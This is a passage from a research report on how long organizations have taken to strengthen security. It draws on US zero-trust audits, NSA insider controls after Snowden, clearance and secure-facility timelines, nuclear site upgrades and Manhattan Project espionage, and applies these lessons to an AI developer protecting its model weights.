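Some of the delay was reasonable. The Voyager 1 spacecraft left Earth in 1977, and a modern security check on its communications could put the mission at risk. Boeing's contract to build a NASA rocket was ten years old, and nobody had thought to include multi-factor authentication when it was signed. Foreign partners often could not use the government's smart cards. But the auditors found that the central office had hardly consulted the people who ran the missions, who said they could have offered the Hubble telescope and other projects as early test cases. NASA also had no central list of its outdated systems, so it could not say how many would have trouble with the new design.

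The IRS, which is part of another of the 24 agencies, was behind in a different area, data protection. CISA rates progress towards zero trust in four stages: traditional, initial, advanced and optimal. The IRS rated itself traditional in five of the eight data protection functions and initial in the other three. The auditors reviewed five of the eight ratings and agreed with them.

The IRS began moving its data into a central inventory in April 2022 and had added 41 of 187 data stores by October 2025, or about one a month. At that pace, the other 146 would take another twelve years. The IRS adds data stores when its programmes decide they are needed, so it may speed up or never add some of them. Labelling sensitive data automatically was one of the tasks due in 2024. The IRS had bought two products that could do this but had not switched the feature on because it had not agreed on the labelling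 rules.

Smaller agencies were no further along. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the CPSC's Zero Trust Implementation* (May 2026) placed the agency at the two lowest stages. It reported no violations, because the agency had submitted the required strategy and neither CISA nor OMB had set a deadline for reaching any particular stage.

Martorana's figure and these audits could both be right, because an agency could have completed nearly all of OMB's tasks and still be at an early stage of zero trust, particularly if the score counted tasks such as appointing a leader. Sean Connelly, who had led CISA's zero-trust work before joining a company that sells zero-trust products, took her figure as a sign of progress in login systems and networks. The IRS audit covered data, which is a later and harder part of the work. The audits also covered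 only three agencies, and inspectors tend to examine areas where they expect trouble.

A wider survey had similar results to the audits, though. GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) examined a programme, begun in 2012, that supplies agencies with monitoring tools. Thirteen years later, and nine months after the zero-trust deadline, 21 of the 23 agencies surveyed had not fully put in place its tools for network security and data protection. Several said they lacked guidance from CISA, but almost all of the 23 said the programme had helped them find badly configured machines and known flaws.

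General security audits from the same period also found poor results. According to its Office of Inspector General, the Department of Health and Human Services was rated "Not Effective" for fiscal year 2025, the sixth year in a row. FedScoop's *VA fails watchdog FISMA audit on IT security, but agency disagrees* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs was deficient in seven areas, although the department disputes the findings and says many of the fixes are under way. Both departments are among the 24 that Martorana placed in the high 90s.

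The official figure is therefore weak evidence that the large agencies had put zero trust into practice. A similar figure from an AI developer would also be weak evidence unless the company published the list of tasks and the share of its systems that those tasks covered.

### The Defense Department's 2027 target

The Defense Department gave itself a later deadline, the end of fiscal year 2027, to reach a basic level of zero trust. Congress had ordered it to write a strategy by 27 September 2022, and the department released one on 21 October. Its 45 component organizations then had a year to submit their own plans.

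The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance* (2025) examined 11 of the 45 plans. Seven had everything the law required, three were incomplete, and the Defense Legal Services Agency still had not submitted one 18 months after the deadline. Officials gave various explanations, including that they needed to identify all their computer equipment before planning what to do with it.

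The department had also not finished its policies for weapon systems, physical infrastructure and operational technology (the equipment that runs machinery). The office in charge said it was still researching which zero-trust methods would work for these systems. Congress had asked for these policies as part of the 2022 strategy. If the department writes them in 2026 or 2027, its components will have little time to buy and install anything before the target date.

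The audit covered strategies and plans, so it provides little evidence of how much zero trust the components had installed. Some may have installed much more than their documents showed. But the auditors found that computers were still being counted two and a half years into a five-year programme, and an organization at that stage is unlikely to be nearly finished.

### The National Security Agency after Snowden

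The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most secret networks. Unlike civilian agencies, it could not blame weak security on a small budget or a shortage of experts. Its budget in 2013 was about $10.8 billion, according to documents that Edward Snowden gave to journalists that year. Snowden, a contractor who worked as a system administrator, had copied a huge number of classified files without anyone stopping him.

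In June 2013, soon after Edward Snowden's leaks became public, NSA director Keith Alexander told Congress that the agency would introduce a two-person rule so that no administrator could copy classified files alone. In August he said the NSA was cutting the number of system administrators by about 90% and automating much of their work. Both were sensible responses to the leaks, and an AI developer would want similar controls on the people who can access its model weights.

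The agency made these changes part of Secure the Net, a programme of 40 initiatives. In August 2016, three years after the leaks, the Defense Department's inspector general reported on seven of the initiatives, all dealing with privileged access. *The New York Times* obtained a censored copy of the report the following year.

The NSA had carried out four of the seven measures at least in part. It had designed a new way of organizing system administration, assessed how many administrators it had, added a second stage to their login, and required two people to be present for access to its data centres and machine rooms. But it had not extended the two-stage login to every high-risk user. It also had no guidance on managing the keys to the server racks in its data centres, and staff did not consistently lock the racks, so someone who got past the two-person rule could find one open.

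The other three initiatives had gone worse. The NSA had not fully installed the technology to monitor what privileged users did. It had not effectively reduced the number of privileged users, or the number of data transfer agents, who are allowed to move files between systems on removable drives. It could not show how many privileged users it had started with, because it had kept the original list by hand in a spreadsheet that became corrupted. The inspector general concluded that the programme had not fully achieved its purpose of reducing the risk from insiders.

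The FBI arrested another NSA contractor, Harold Martin, that same month. He had been taking classified material home for about two decades, including during the years of Secure the Net. An NSA employee, Nghia Pho, also took secret files home until 2015. Both men later pleaded guilty. Both had started before Snowden's leaks and were able to continue for well over a year after the reforms began. Because they had started earlier, their cases do not show that the reforms made no difference.

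### Why expertise, money and motive were not enough

The inspector general's main explanation was that the NSA had no overall strategy for carrying out the initiatives and measuring whether they were complete. Unlike an instruction to disconnect Orion, an instruction to reduce the number of privileged users has no clear end point. Without a starting figure and a target, managers could remove some people's access, report progress and stop.

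Most of the agencies described here had trouble because they lacked complete records of their systems, equipment or data. NASA had no list of its outdated systems, parts of the Defense Department had not identified all their equipment, and the IRS had catalogued less than a quarter of its data stores. An organization cannot restrict access to something it doesn't know it has, so it has to make the list first, which is one reason several years can pass before an outsider sees much improvement.

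Removing privileged access can also disrupt necessary work. The NSA's administrators needed broad powers to keep its systems running, and its analysts needed data moved between networks. Whenever someone lost access, someone else had to do that person's work or wait for it to be done. NASA had a similar problem on a smaller scale when its central office tried to make its Adobe software safer. The office disabled links inside engineering drawings without telling the engineers, which slowed work on Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon. Repeated disruptions like these give managers good reason to resist further restrictions.

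An AI developer would face stronger resistance of this kind, because many of its researchers work with the model weights every day. It may also have a competitor only months behind, whereas the NSA had no rival that would overtake it while it locked its server racks. But the developer's leaders can cut off access in an afternoon if they are willing to slow the research.

The NSA may also have become less motivated over time. Alexander retired in March 2014, nine months after the first leaks, and the agency had many other priorities. The IRS dropped its encryption work when the Treasury's priorities changed, and Google gave its zero-trust migration less attention after the main rollout succeeded. A breach or an alarming test result seems to hold an organization's attention for some months, while much of the work takes years. This is less of a problem if a company cannot release or train its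 next model until an outside auditor confirms that the work is finished.

More money would have helped some of the civilian agencies. NASA and the others received no extra funding for zero trust, and one of the requirements that GAO found only partly complete was for OMB to include the cost of sharing threat information in the annual budget. But money was probably not the main obstacle everywhere, because the NSA had the funds and still had unlocked racks and a missing list three years later.

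Government agencies probably upgrade more slowly than a private company would, because they buy equipment under stricter rules and cannot easily dismiss people or drop old systems. Their timetables are therefore a poor guide to exactly how long an AI developer would need. The audits are better evidence of how far an organization's own account can differ from what an auditor finds, and the NSA's case suggests that technical skill does not remove that difference. The auditors, however, mostly checked whether protections were in place and did not test them by trying to steal anything.

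## Time needed to clear staff and build secure facilities

Vetting staff and setting up secure buildings are two of the slower parts of raising security. According to the latest official figures, a contractor's employee waits about eight months for a US Top Secret clearance, and contractors say that getting a secure facility approved takes 12 to 18 months.

### How a person gets a clearance

A security clearance is a government decision that someone may be trusted with classified information. Officials label information Secret if its release could seriously damage national security, and Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. People can't apply on their own. They need a federal agency or a cleared company to sponsor them for a particular job, and they normally have to be US citizens.

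Applicants for a security clearance first fill out a long form about their past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, then checks criminal, credit and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them. An official then weighs the results and decides whether to grant the clearance, a stage called adjudication. Automated checks continue for as long as the person holds the clearance.

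Even people with a Top Secret clearance need further approval to see some intelligence, known as sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Some agencies also require a polygraph test before granting access. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* puts the average wait for applicants to its agencies at 9 to 12 months.

### Current processing times

DCSA presented its newest figures for contractors' employees in September 2026, and the news site ClearanceJobs reported them. They are averages over all cases.

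| Stage | Secret, days | Top Secret, days |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

Six months earlier, the totals were 156 and 227 days, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). Those figures left out the slowest tenth of cases, so it is unclear how much of the increase is real.

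Government-wide figures are lower. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, projects 82 days for the group of jobs that includes Secret clearances and 146 for the group that includes Top Secret, against targets of 40 and 75 (*Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, 2026). These figures also omit the slowest tenth of cases, and they cover government employees as well as contractors. An AI developer that needs its whole team should plan with the slower figures, since some of its staff may fall in the slowest tenth.

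Adjudication is now the longest stage, partly because DCSA sped up the one before it. The agency cut its pending investigations from 259,000 in the summer of 2024 to about 100,000 in early 2026. The finished cases reached the adjudicators in a rush, and the adjudicators had a backlog of 12,000 by March, according to NISPPAC (2026), a committee where officials and contractors discuss the rules for classified work. Pending investigations have also risen again. The council's main report gives 121,000 for the spring quarter, while its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives more than 152,000.

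Older figures are less reliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86% of the processing times it analysed were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. Much of the data that officials gave Congress and the public for 2020 to 2024 understated how long the process took. Officials say they have since corrected the method.

AI may shorten some of the work. In June, a DCSA official described using it for "little tiny decisions" that staff then review (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The September averages don't yet show anything like a fall from months to hours.

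### Starting work before the decision

Most people start work before the final decision. An agency can make a preliminary determination from the applicant's form, fingerprints and a few of the most informative record checks. In the spring of 2026, these determinations took an average of 11 days for the group that includes Secret clearances and 24 days for the group that includes Top Secret.

The council estimates that about 80% of people who go through vetting start this way. Only about half of agencies had sent in their data the quarter before, and the 80% includes many jobs with no access to secrets. The estimate is therefore a weak guide to how many people get an interim clearance, which gives temporary access to classified information. An interim clearance generally doesn't cover the most closely held material, including SCI.

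### Clearing 2,000 employees

Suppose an AI developer with 2,000 employees reaches its trigger, and the government agrees the same day to sponsor all of them for Top Secret. Suppose also that 15% of them either refuse to apply or are not US citizens. The 15% is invented, and a developer that recruits worldwide could well have a higher share. NISPPAC heard that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably, so:

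2,000 − 300 = 1,700 applicants

1,700 × 0.98 = 1,666 people cleared

The developer loses 334 people from its secret work, or about one in six. If it needs 90 days to hire replacements for the 300 who never applied for clearance, and another 243 days to clear them, the replacements start after 11 months on average. The developer learns that the other 34 were refused clearance only as their cases end, so their replacements would arrive about 19 months after the trigger.

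The wait is expensive even for the people who pass. If applicants can't work near the model weights until they are cleared, the developer loses

1,700 × 243 ÷ 365 ≈ 1,130 person-years

of work on its most important model, although the applicants could do something else in the meantime. If 80% of them got interim access after 24 days, the loss would fall to about 320 person-years. But if 2% of those 1,360 people later failed, 27 people would have had access for about seven months before the government turned them down. The early checks would probably catch some of them, so 27 is likely too high, but a foreign intelligence service may need only one.

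A single developer would not overload the clearance system, since 2,000 cases is less than 2% of pending investigations. It could also avoid most of these clearances by giving only 200 people access to the weights. The NSA tried to reduce its number of privileged users and largely failed, but limiting access is easier for a developer that designs its systems for a small group from the start. Clearances don't depend on what a model can do, so a developer with a willing sponsor could get them years before its trigger.

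### Clearing the company

A company needs a facility clearance before it can hold classified contracts. More than 12,500 sites have one. The company must appoint a security officer, name its key managers, who need personal clearances at the same level, and disclose its foreign ties. If a foreign investor could influence the company in a way that endangers secrets, the company and the government must first agree on safeguards, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). Contractors told NISPPAC that one question on the ownership form can take months of internal work to answer. An AI developer with investors and customers in many countries would probably find that question at least as hard.

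Astafan, Browning and colleagues (2023), in *Industrial Security as A Barrier to Non-Traditional Vendor Participation*, counted 11 major processes, with instructions spread over 18 guides on four websites. Applicants make many mistakes, and JD Supra, a legal news site, reported in 2024 that DCSA was rejecting 70% of packages for new or upgraded facility clearances and that a package went through 2.5 rounds on average. According to ClearanceJobs, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA is testing TurboFCL, a tool that helps companies fill in the forms correctly.

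There is no official average for how long it takes a company to get a facility clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) says it is "unable to provide a timeline due to many variables", according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a job site for cleared workers. A Top Secret clearance for one manager takes 243 days on average, so a company whose managers have no clearances is unlikely to get a final decision much sooner.

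A developer also cannot begin this process on its own. Astafan and colleagues describe a paradox in which a company needs a sponsor to get a clearance, often needs a contract to get a sponsor, and needs a clearance to read the classified invitations to bid. Under harden on trigger, a developer with no classified work would have to persuade an agency to sponsor it after the trigger, which would add to the total time needed.

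### What a secure room requires

SCI may be handled only in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, which can be a single room or a whole building. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) and its technical standards have governed SCIFs since 2010, and the draft SL5 standard borrows from both.

Before building starts, the sponsoring agency's accrediting official must approve the design and a construction security plan. The plan covers who may work on the site and how the company will stop anyone from hiding a listening device in the walls. Workers build the walls from the true floor to the true ceiling, above any suspended panels. A typical wall has three layers of plasterboard with sound insulation, so that people outside can't follow a conversation. Any duct or vent big enough for a person to squeeze through needs steel bars or a similar barrier, and workers must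 seal the gaps around pipes and cables.

Computers and cables give off faint radio signals from which an attacker may be able to reconstruct data. The government calls this problem and its remedies TEMPEST. A government specialist looks at the equipment, the building and the distance to public areas, then decides what the room needs, such as metal foil in the walls, filters on the power lines or more space between cables carrying secret data and ordinary cables. Contractors complained to NISPPAC that a new assessment tool was rating almost every case as high risk, which would force them to spend heavily on refitting existing rooms.

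The main door needs an approved combination lock and a way of checking who comes in during the day. Alarms cover the room when it is empty, and guards must be able to respond within a set time, often 15 minutes if staff lock all material in safes and 5 minutes if they leave it out. The accrediting official then checks the finished room against the plans and a long checklist. Computers for classified work need separate approval. For contractors under DCSA, that approval took an average of 64 days in early 2026, within the 90-day limit.

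A secure data centre is harder to build than a secure office because AI chips need large openings for power and cooling. Each opening could let through a person, a sound or a signal.

### How long construction takes

Contractors told NISPPAC that accrediting a facility takes 12 to 18 months. They want simpler rules, so they have a reason to emphasize the slow cases. It is also unclear how much of that time was spent on building and how much on waiting for officials.

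Large buildings take years to complete. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, began building its headquarters in Virginia in 2007 and moved in during 2011, meeting a legal deadline that September. The move came six years after the decision to consolidate its offices there. Its newer campus in St. Louis took almost six years to build, from November 2019 to September 2025. Both projects included a lot of ordinary construction, so the security rules account for only part of the time. But a developer that orders a secure data centre after its trigger is met has to wait for the ordinary construction as well as the security work.

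### Nuclear weapons sites after September 2001

The US Department of Energy (DOE) had to strengthen sites that were already among the best guarded in the country. It keeps plutonium and highly enriched uranium at its weapons laboratories and factories. Each site must be able to defeat the attackers described in a classified document called the design basis threat, which sets out how many there might be, what weapons they might carry and whether an insider might help them. RAND's security levels serve the same purpose for AI developers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, DOE decided that its 1999 design basis threat underestimated the attackers.

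The DOE sites raised their alert levels at once, with more patrols and stricter checks at the gates. In its April 2004 review, GAO reported that these measures cost between about $18,000 and nearly $200,000 a week at each site. They also left guards tired and short of training, and some quit. DOE generally did not use its computer models or mock attacks to find out whether the extra patrols would stop an attack.

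DOE took until May 2003, 20 months after the September 11 attacks, to issue a new description of the attackers its sites should be prepared to face. GAO blamed a late intelligence assessment, slow internal reviews and sharp arguments over how big the threat was and who would pay to meet it. In most cases the new document still assumed a smaller force than the intelligence agencies did. The sites had until the end of September 2006 to comply. GAO thought this deadline was probably unrealistic for some sites because DOE had been slow to issue guidance, draw up plans and request funding.

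In October 2004 DOE again strengthened the attackers assumed in its design basis threat and moved the deadline to October 2008. To meet the new standard, it planned, among other things, to turn the guards into an elite force modelled on military special forces. GAO reviewed five of the sites in July 2005 and said it was uncertain whether they would meet the deadline. Guards at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas went on strike for 44 days in 2007, partly because they feared that tougher fitness standards would cost older guards their jobs. In August 2008, two months before the deadline, DOE replaced the design basis threat with a different policy.

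DOE also tried to reduce the number of places it had to guard.

| Step | Date | Months after the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Alert levels raised | September 2001 | 0 |
| New description of the attackers | May 2003 | 20 |
| Stronger attackers, later deadline | October 2004 | 37 |
| Most dangerous material out of a vulnerable Los Alamos site | November 2005 | 50 |
| Same for Sandia National Laboratories | February 2008 | 77 |
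| New uranium store opens at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee | January 2010 | 100 |
| Most dangerous material out of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | September 2012 | 132 |

Even these figures make DOE look slightly faster than it was, because it had announced the Los Alamos move in April 2000 and was already planning the Y-12 store before the attacks. Livermore, however, finished two years ahead of its original schedule. The Y-12 store cost $549 million.

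GAO reported in 2009 that inspectors had given Livermore the lowest possible rating for its guards' performance in April 2008. By the time of that inspection, the laboratory had been working under tougher rules for almost five years, and its own checks had missed the problems.

On the night of 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences around the Y-12 store with bolt cutters and painted slogans on its outer wall. Nobody stopped them from reaching the building, on which the site had spent more than ten years and over half a billion dollars. DOE's inspector general found that a camera that should have shown them had been broken for months, and that guards had become used to false alarms. The activists did not get inside, and the building itself might well have held against armed attackers.

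An AI developer could avoid some of these delays. It can decide now which attackers it must be able to stop, which would save it the 20 months that DOE spent arguing. It can also move or delete model weights in days, while moving plutonium requires special containers and armed convoys. But DOE started with trained guards, cleared staff and fenced sites, and it had practised for years against the kind of attack it needed to stop.

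### Ways to go faster

An organization can remove some of the delay without reducing security. In a pilot project, the Air Force cut the time it takes to give already cleared people access to SCI by 60% to 80%, according to a defence official at the NISPPAC meeting. Most other ways to save time involve tradeoffs.

Interim clearances spare individuals most of the wait, but they mean trusting some people whom a full investigation would reject. Companies may soon get something similar. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced plans to sponsor temporary facility clearances for start-ups (DefenseScoop, 2026). These would let a company take part in classified conversations before it wins a major contract. An AI developer with such a clearance would still need a secure building.

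*Waivers and self-approval.* The head of an intelligence agency can waive parts of ICD 705. A room built under a waiver opens sooner but has a known weakness, and other agencies may decline to use it. Since January 2026, contractors have also been able to approve their own open storage areas, where staff can leave classified material out of safes. This removes the wait for an inspector, but also the inspector's independent check. DCSA recorded 815 security violations at contractors in fiscal year 2025, mostly classified data ending up on ordinary computers, so even companies that have passed inspection make mistakes.

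A manufacturer can build a prefabricated SCIF as a set of panels or a container while the customer prepares the site. This shortens only the building work, because the customer still needs a sponsor, alarms, guards and the final inspection. Prefabricated SCIFs suit meetings and small offices, but they would be little help to a developer that has to protect thousands of AI chips.

A developer could skip most of the construction by renting secure space. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* proposes this for small companies, and Congress has approved a pilot programme in which a provider runs classified systems for several of them. A defence official told NISPPAC that services of this kind would resolve up to 70% of the issues raised in MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026), a review that made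 more than 170 recommendations. Tenants give up some control, and one breach at the provider could expose several of them.

Moving can also interrupt work for years. Scientists had used the Los Alamos site that DOE emptied in 2005 for experiments with nuclear chain reactions. In December 2002, DOE chose an existing high-security building in Nevada to house the experiments, but scientists did not restart them there until 2011. A developer could copy its model's weights to an existing secure site much faster, but it could keep using the model there only if the site had enough chips and electricity.

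## Wartime security at weapons projects, factories and government data centres

Organizations that raise their security in peacetime spend much of the time waiting for money, permission and consent. A government at war can seize land, censor newspapers and order people to move, so wartime projects show how fast an organization can raise its security when it faces few legal limits. During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the US Army took about six months to choose a site in Tennessee, remove the residents and fence the land. Soviet spies inside the project still took enough information for the Soviet Union to copy one of the bombs.

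### How the Army secured the Manhattan Project

The scientists had some security before the Army arrived. In April 1940 the National Research Council set up a committee that persuaded most physicists not to publish work on splitting uranium. That June the government's uranium research came under rules that required clearances for employees and limited what each group could know, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. These arrangements were adequate for a few university laboratories, but in 1942 the work spread to industrial firms and eventually to tens of thousands of workers. The programme's leaders handed it to the Army that year, partly because they thought the Army was best at keeping secrets.

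The table shows what the Army did next. Some of the dates come from Y-12's *A brief overview of some historical details* (2013), a history by one of the Tennessee plants, and from Stewart's *CIC Detachment Activates for Manhattan Project* (2023). The date for the fences comes from a weaker source, *Atomic City, USA* (2012).

| Date | Step | Months after the Army's takeover |
|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | An Army engineer takes charge and soon forms a security section | 0 |
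| September 1942 | The War Department approves the purchase of 56,000 acres in Tennessee | 3 |
| February 1943 | The project gets its own intelligence section | 8 |
| March 1943 | The old residents have left the Tennessee site, which has fences and checkpoints | 9 |
| June 1943 | Written rules limit what the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories may tell each other | 12 |
| December 1943 | The project forms a counterintelligence detachment of 162 people | 18 |
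| Around the end of 1944 | The detachment reaches 309 people | 30 |

The Army moved quickly in Tennessee because it could take the land. About 1,000 families lived there, and many came home to find eviction notices on their doors, trees or gates, according to the Tennessee State Library and Archives. The Army was supposed to give them six weeks to leave but gave some only two, and it forced some out before paying them. It also had to fence only one side of the site, because the Clinch River ran around the other three, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia. Armed guards controlled the entrances to the new town of Oak Ridge, which grew to 75,000 people and stayed closed to the public until 1949.

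The Army took longer to organize its investigators than to build its fences. The project got a full counterintelligence force of its own only after eighteen months, and that force roughly doubled over the following year. Its agents worked from 11 branch offices around the country. They guarded the leading scientists and sometimes posed as hotel clerks, electricians or gamblers.

Tagg (2016), in *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project*, puts the number of background investigations at 400,000. Even at its largest, the detachment would have had to handle

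400,000 ÷ 309 ≈ 1,300 investigations per person.

An agent who served for three full years would have needed to finish more than one investigation a day, in addition to other duties. Most of the 400,000 investigations were therefore probably quick checks of existing records, some of them done by other agencies. The National Counterintelligence Center describes a more thorough investigation that the Army kept for people whose routine check had raised a doubt or found too little information. A Top Secret clearance now takes eight months and includes interviews that most of the project's workers never had, so the wartime figure is weak evidence that anyone can vet people both quickly and well.

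The Army also let people start work before it had finished checking them, and sometimes ignored what it found. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had worked on the project since late 1941 with only an interim clearance when General Leslie Groves, who ran it, made him head of the Los Alamos laboratory in February 1943. Oppenheimer had given money to Communist-supported causes, and several of his friends and relatives were or had been Communists. In June an Army investigator reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party. Groves ordered the clearance in July anyway, because he considered Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project".

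Nobody has found good evidence that Oppenheimer spied, so taking that risk probably did no harm. But the project also employed the chemist Clarence Hiskey on sensitive research, even though his former professors had told Army investigators that he was outspokenly pro-Soviet. He was already working for Soviet military intelligence, as Klehr and Haynes (2023) recount in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*.

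### Limiting what each worker knew

Groves thought the heart of security was compartmentalization, or telling each person only what the job requires. The Army applied it to almost everything. Engineers divided the blueprints of the production plants so that no one person could learn much from them. Suppliers were not allowed to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and plant managers split orders for raw materials among several firms. Most workers did not know what their plant was making. Officials invented a plausible but false explanation for workers at one of the uranium plants.

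Scientists were harder to separate, because they needed one another's results. In June 1943 Groves and the heads of the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories agreed on which subjects their staff could discuss and named the people who could discuss them. To discuss the most sensitive subjects, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the Manhattan Project by 18 months. He argued that nobody realized early enough that they could make bombs from light uranium, because the relevant facts were kept in different compartments. Another physicist, Edward Condon, left Los Alamos after a month and compared the rules to working "with three hands tied behind your back". General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, thought compartmentalization made people more efficient by keeping them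 to their own tasks.

Szilard's figure is impossible to check, and he was one of the policy's fiercest critics. But Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, had similar but milder worries, so the policy probably slowed the research somewhat. An AI developer that imposed similar rules after a trigger would probably lose some speed and a few people, as the Manhattan Project lost Condon.

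The policy also protected some secrets much better than others. Workers on the assembly line could learn little about the bomb, but the physicists designing it had to know how it worked, and two of the physicists at Los Alamos were spies.

### What the Soviet spies took, and when they were found

The table lists the best-documented spies in the project. Its main sources are the work of Klehr and Haynes and *The Project Y Spies* (2020), a talk by Carr, the senior historian at Los Alamos.

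| Spy | Access to the project | Began spying | Identified | What the Soviet Union got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarence Hiskey, chemist | By early 1942 | By early 1942 | 1944 | Unclear, but probably a large amount of technical material |
| Klaus Fuchs, physicist | 1941 in Britain, 1943 in the US | 1942 | 1949 | Detailed information on the plutonium bomb |
| Theodore Hall, physicist | January 1944 | October 1944 | By March 1951 | The first information directly from Los Alamos |
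| David Greenglass, Army machinist | 1944 | Late 1944 or early 1945 | 1950 | Little of use by itself, but it confirmed other reports |
| Oscar Seborer, Army technician | 1944 | Unknown | 1955 | Uncertain |

Sources disagree about when Fuchs began spying. The National Counterintelligence Center says he first passed information on the bomb in June 1945, but The National Archives in Britain, which hold his security file, say he volunteered to the Russians in 1942. The British date is probably more accurate, because the file gives a detailed account of his spying. Fuchs had received his clearance in Britain and came to the United States with a British team, so the Army was relying on British vetting.

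The Army caught some spies quickly. A Communist Party official approached an employee of the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, in October 1942, and investigators knew by February 1943 that information was leaking. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted those it could and gave them harmless jobs where it could watch them. The Army stopped another leak at Berkeley the following year.

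Hiskey's case went worse, even though the Army identified him during the war. Investigators became suspicious in 1944 and saw him meeting Arthur Adams, a Soviet intelligence officer. The Army called Hiskey up for military service and posted him near the Arctic Circle. An agent who searched his luggage found seven pages of top-secret notes. But by August 1944, Adams had already sent Moscow nearly 5,000 pages of material, along with samples of uranium and beryllium.

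The FBI then put Adams under close surveillance and searched his hotel room. About a month after the search, he still loaded a heavy suitcase containing his last batch of papers into a Soviet consul's car. The Army did not want him prosecuted, because a trial would have drawn attention to the bomb. Adams eventually escaped to the Soviet Union, and nobody charged Hiskey with espionage.

The Army caught none of the four spies at Los Alamos before the war ended. The official history nevertheless claimed that the project's investigators had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and Carr says stolen information allowed it to copy the American plutonium weapon.

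The evidence that exposed Fuchs and Hall came from outside the project. American codebreakers in the Venona programme deciphered wartime Soviet cables and found references to both men. Fuchs then confessed and named his courier, who led the FBI to Greenglass. Seborer went undetected until a lawyer who had been his link to the Soviet Union mentioned him to an FBI informant in 1954 and 1955, according to Klehr and Haynes's *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (2019). By then Seborer was living in Moscow.

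The Army's investigators handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked information, about 100 of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. Agents once looked into several Southern clergymen who had preached about the energy in uranium 235, and traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. The investigators were much better at finding people who talked too much than people who were careful not to.

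Fences, badges and guards could not have stopped these spies, because they all had permission to be there. The measures may have worked better against Germany and Japan. The Army found no German or Japanese espionage against the project, but it is hard to tell whether security kept their agents out or neither country tried very hard.

### Guards and inspections at American war factories

German agents blew up a munitions depot on Black Tom Island, across the harbour from Manhattan, in 1916, and American officials feared more sabotage when war returned to Europe in 1939. The FBI began to survey defence plants. Its agents noted weak points in each factory's protection and suggested improvements. According to the FBI, at least one agent in each of its 42 field offices was trained in this work.

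By February 1941 the FBI had surveyed 1,200 plants, the attorney general announced in a report reprinted in Papers Past's *Checking Sabotage in U.S.* That is about 70 plants a month over the 17 months since war began in Europe, or roughly 29 for each field office. The surveys also became shorter. Early ones described the whole factory, while those from 1941 concentrated on its weaknesses, according to SNAC's *United States. Federal Bureau of Investigation*, an archival catalogue.

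The FBI's part was nearly over by the time the United States was fully at war. The Navy took over the surveys of plants that worked for it on 1 June 1941, and the Army did the same on 5 January 1942, according to the US National Archives' *Classification 99*. The count of 1,200 therefore covers only the early part of the programme. It is also a count of inspections, and does not show how many factory owners then hired guards, put up lights and fences, and issued badges.

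Many factories fingerprinted their workers and gave them badges with photographs. From 1942 the Army also swore in factory guards as auxiliary military police, which put them under military discipline. The FBI had processed 100 million fingerprint cards by 1946, many of them from soldiers and defence workers. Fingerprints could reveal an applicant's criminal record or false name, but they were of little use against someone like Greenglass, who had no record and used his own name.

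Very little enemy sabotage came to light. The National Archives note that the FBI opened the vast majority of its sabotage cases between 1939 and 1945, but almost none involved a deliberate act. In one wartime year the courts convicted 90 people of sabotage. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, told TIME readers in his annual report that there was no evidence of foreign direction, and blamed malice, spite and pranks. A few cases remain unresolved. Investigators never established what caused the September 1940 explosion at a gunpowder factory in Kenvil, New Jersey, which killed about 50 people.

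The Manhattan Project had the same experience. Someone drove nails through the covering of important electric cables at Oak Ridge, and the Army suspected disgruntled employees. When the first large magnets at the uranium plant failed, investigators found rust and dirt left by the manufacturer. The enemy came closest to interrupting production by chance, in a way that guards at the gates could not have prevented. In March 1945 a Japanese balloon carrying bombs drifted across the Pacific and hit a power line, which briefly shut down the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State.

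A lack of sabotage is poor evidence of good security, because a factory that nobody attacks will suffer no sabotage with or without guards. Hoover nevertheless wrote that the only test of the FBI's work was "the absence of sabotage". Germany made one serious attempt, in June 1942, when submarines landed eight saboteurs on Long Island and in Florida with plans to attack aluminium plants, among other targets. One of them, George Dasch, gave himself up to the FBI, which had the whole group in custody about two weeks after the first landing. None of them reached a factory, so the attempt did not test whether the fences and badges would have stopped them.

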